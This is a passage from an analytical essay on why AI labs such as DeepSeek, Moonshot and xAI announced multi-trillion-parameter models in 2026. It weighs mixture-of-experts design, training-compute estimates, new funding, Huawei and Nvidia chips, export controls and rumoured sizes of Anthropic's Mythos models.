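Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek multiplied its total parameters by 2.4 but its active parameters by only 1.3. Moonshot's K3 has 1.75 times V4-Pro's total parameters and 2.1 times its active parameters, so computation per token grew more than model size. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and still activates 40% fewer parameters than GPT-3 did in 2020.

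Training compute can therefore stay modest while total size grows. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) cites an estimate by Chinese media that a 2-trillion-parameter model needs 50 to 60 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek's next model activates 3% of its parameters, or 60 billion, its training compute would be

6 × (6 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

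This is about half the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, for a model with five times as many parameters.

An 8-trillion-parameter model would be a bigger step. It would use about 245 billion parameters per token with V4-Pro's active share, or about 300 billion with K3's, which is five or six times V4-Pro's computation. If DeepSeek activated only 1% of the parameters, the model would use 80 billion. Outsiders have no reliable figure for Mythos's active parameters, so a rival that matched its estimated total might build a model that uses several times more or less computation per token than Mythos does.

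Huxiu considers the mixture-of-experts design the most direct reason for the return of very large models. The design explains how labs can afford them, but not why total parameter counts jumped in 2026, because Google had already built a mixture-of-experts model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters by 2021. Recent refinements to the design may matter more. Moonshot claims that K3's design makes about 2.5 times better use of scale than its predecessor K2's.

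### Money, chips and long tasks

New funding helped DeepSeek. Its second round of outside investment stood at about 50 billion yuan in September, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) puts the completed round at roughly 100 billion. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* describes computing power as the central priority. DeepSeek may have planned an 8-trillion-parameter model simply because it could now pay for one.

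The money may also have encouraged the announcements. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the figure of 8 trillion in a meeting with investors, and Musk gave his 6 trillion at an investment conference. In a filing quoted by *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), SpaceX told prospective shareholders that its next Grok would reach "multiple trillions of parameters" and listed more AI computing among the uses for their money. A large number appeals to investors, who want to hear that a company will be among the leaders. If capital is the main cause, the plans should shrink when it becomes scarce. This may soon be tested, since Bloomberg reports that trouble in the AI boom pushed the American stock market into a correction on 20 November.

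The supply of chips could determine when DeepSeek builds its largest model. Liang expects Huawei to deliver chips for training between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, and he called the move to Chinese chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets. According to an estimate in The Standard, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs about 30,000 chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series, or about 60,000 of the older 910C. If an 8-trillion-parameter model takes four times as much compute, finishing it in the same time would need about 120,000 of the newer chips or 240,000 of the older ones. DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek raises more than €10bn in new funding round*. That number would be enough only if they were the newer chips.

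Chip makers also have an interest in larger models, which increase demand for their products. In September Huawei presented a design for linking up to a million processors, which it said could train models with 40 trillion parameters. Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* quotes Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, predicting that six or seven Chinese labs would aim for 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years and would need equipment on that scale. An industry analyst quoted in Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters next year, with a few near 10 trillion.

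Nvidia makes very large models easier to train by giving away software. In late November it demonstrated a new system on its own 2-trillion-parameter model and released the code (*Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях*, 2026). The system reached 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second on 12,288 processors. At that speed, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP calculated above for DeepSeek's next model would take about 18 days. When Nvidia tripled the number of processors from 4,096, it lost less than 2% of the expected gain in speed. Any lab with enough Nvidia chips can use the software, so it is a good example of a common cause, but it arrived too late to explain the summer's plans.

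Another explanation, from Huxiu, is that AI agents' long tasks may combine searching, programming and reading images, and a model with more total parameters has more room to be good at all of them. This is plausible, and Li's finding that obscure facts take up parameters supports part of it. But nobody has shown that agents need 5 or 10 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's own tests, including one of command-line work, K3 came close to Fable 5 with little more than half its estimated size.

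Developers far from the frontier are building larger models too. The Indian start-up Sarvam is working on a trillion-parameter model, nearly ten times the size of its current one, at an expected cost of $150 million to $200 million, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026). BharatGen, a consortium funded by the Indian government, is also working on a trillion-parameter model. Neither could expect to build a larger model than Anthropic, and BharatGen has little commercial reason to try. A demonstration effect or a common cause would probably lead developers like these to build larger models.

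### Aiming at a rumoured number

OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-3 gave Chinese and Korean developers a reason to build their own models, and Chinese companies had a similar reason in 2026. According to Chang, Anthropic suspended access to Mythos and Fable worldwide that June, after the US government imposed export controls. A Chinese company that had hoped to use such models would then have had to build one or rely on another Chinese company to build it, even if it had no wish to compete with Anthropic abroad.

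The leader's jump was smaller this time than GPT-3's tenfold one. If Mythos 5 has 8 trillion parameters, it is about 4.4 times the reported size of GPT-4 and 2.7 times the size Musk gave for Grok 4. Rivals have also had less time to respond. No one announced a model comparable to GPT-3 until a year after its release, and Mythos 5 had been out for less than six months in November 2026. ByteDance and xAI had not released models of 5 trillion parameters or more by then, but this is weak evidence about whether they will.

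Meta could copy GPT-3 from OpenAI's paper, but a rival that wants to match Mythos has only an estimate of its total size. Estimates from Li's test of factual knowledge can be wrong by a factor of three. If the Mythos estimate is equally uncertain, the model could have anywhere from about 2.7 trillion to 24 trillion parameters. K3 might already be larger than Mythos 5, and a lab that spends billions of dollars to build a larger model than its rival's might never find out whether it succeeded.

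Rivals can see how well the models perform, and Musk sets his goals by performance. In September he said he hoped for a "Fable/GPT-6 level model" within two or three months. In November he admitted that Grok 4.8, with its 2.5 trillion parameters, would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece." Opus 5.5 is cheaper than Anthropic's largest model.

A rumour can still influence a budget if managers believe it. DeepSeek's target of 8 trillion parameters equals the industry's estimate for Mythos 5, and Alibaba's range runs from the estimate for Fable 5 to a little above the one for Mythos 5. Both companies could have been aiming at Anthropic, but neither has explained its choice, and 8 trillion is also four times the size of the model DeepSeek is training now. If Anthropic revealed that Mythos 5 had only 3 trillion parameters, a lab that had chosen 8 trillion to match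 it would have good reason to cut its plan, while a lab that had worked out 8 trillion from its own scaling law and budget would have much less reason to change anything.
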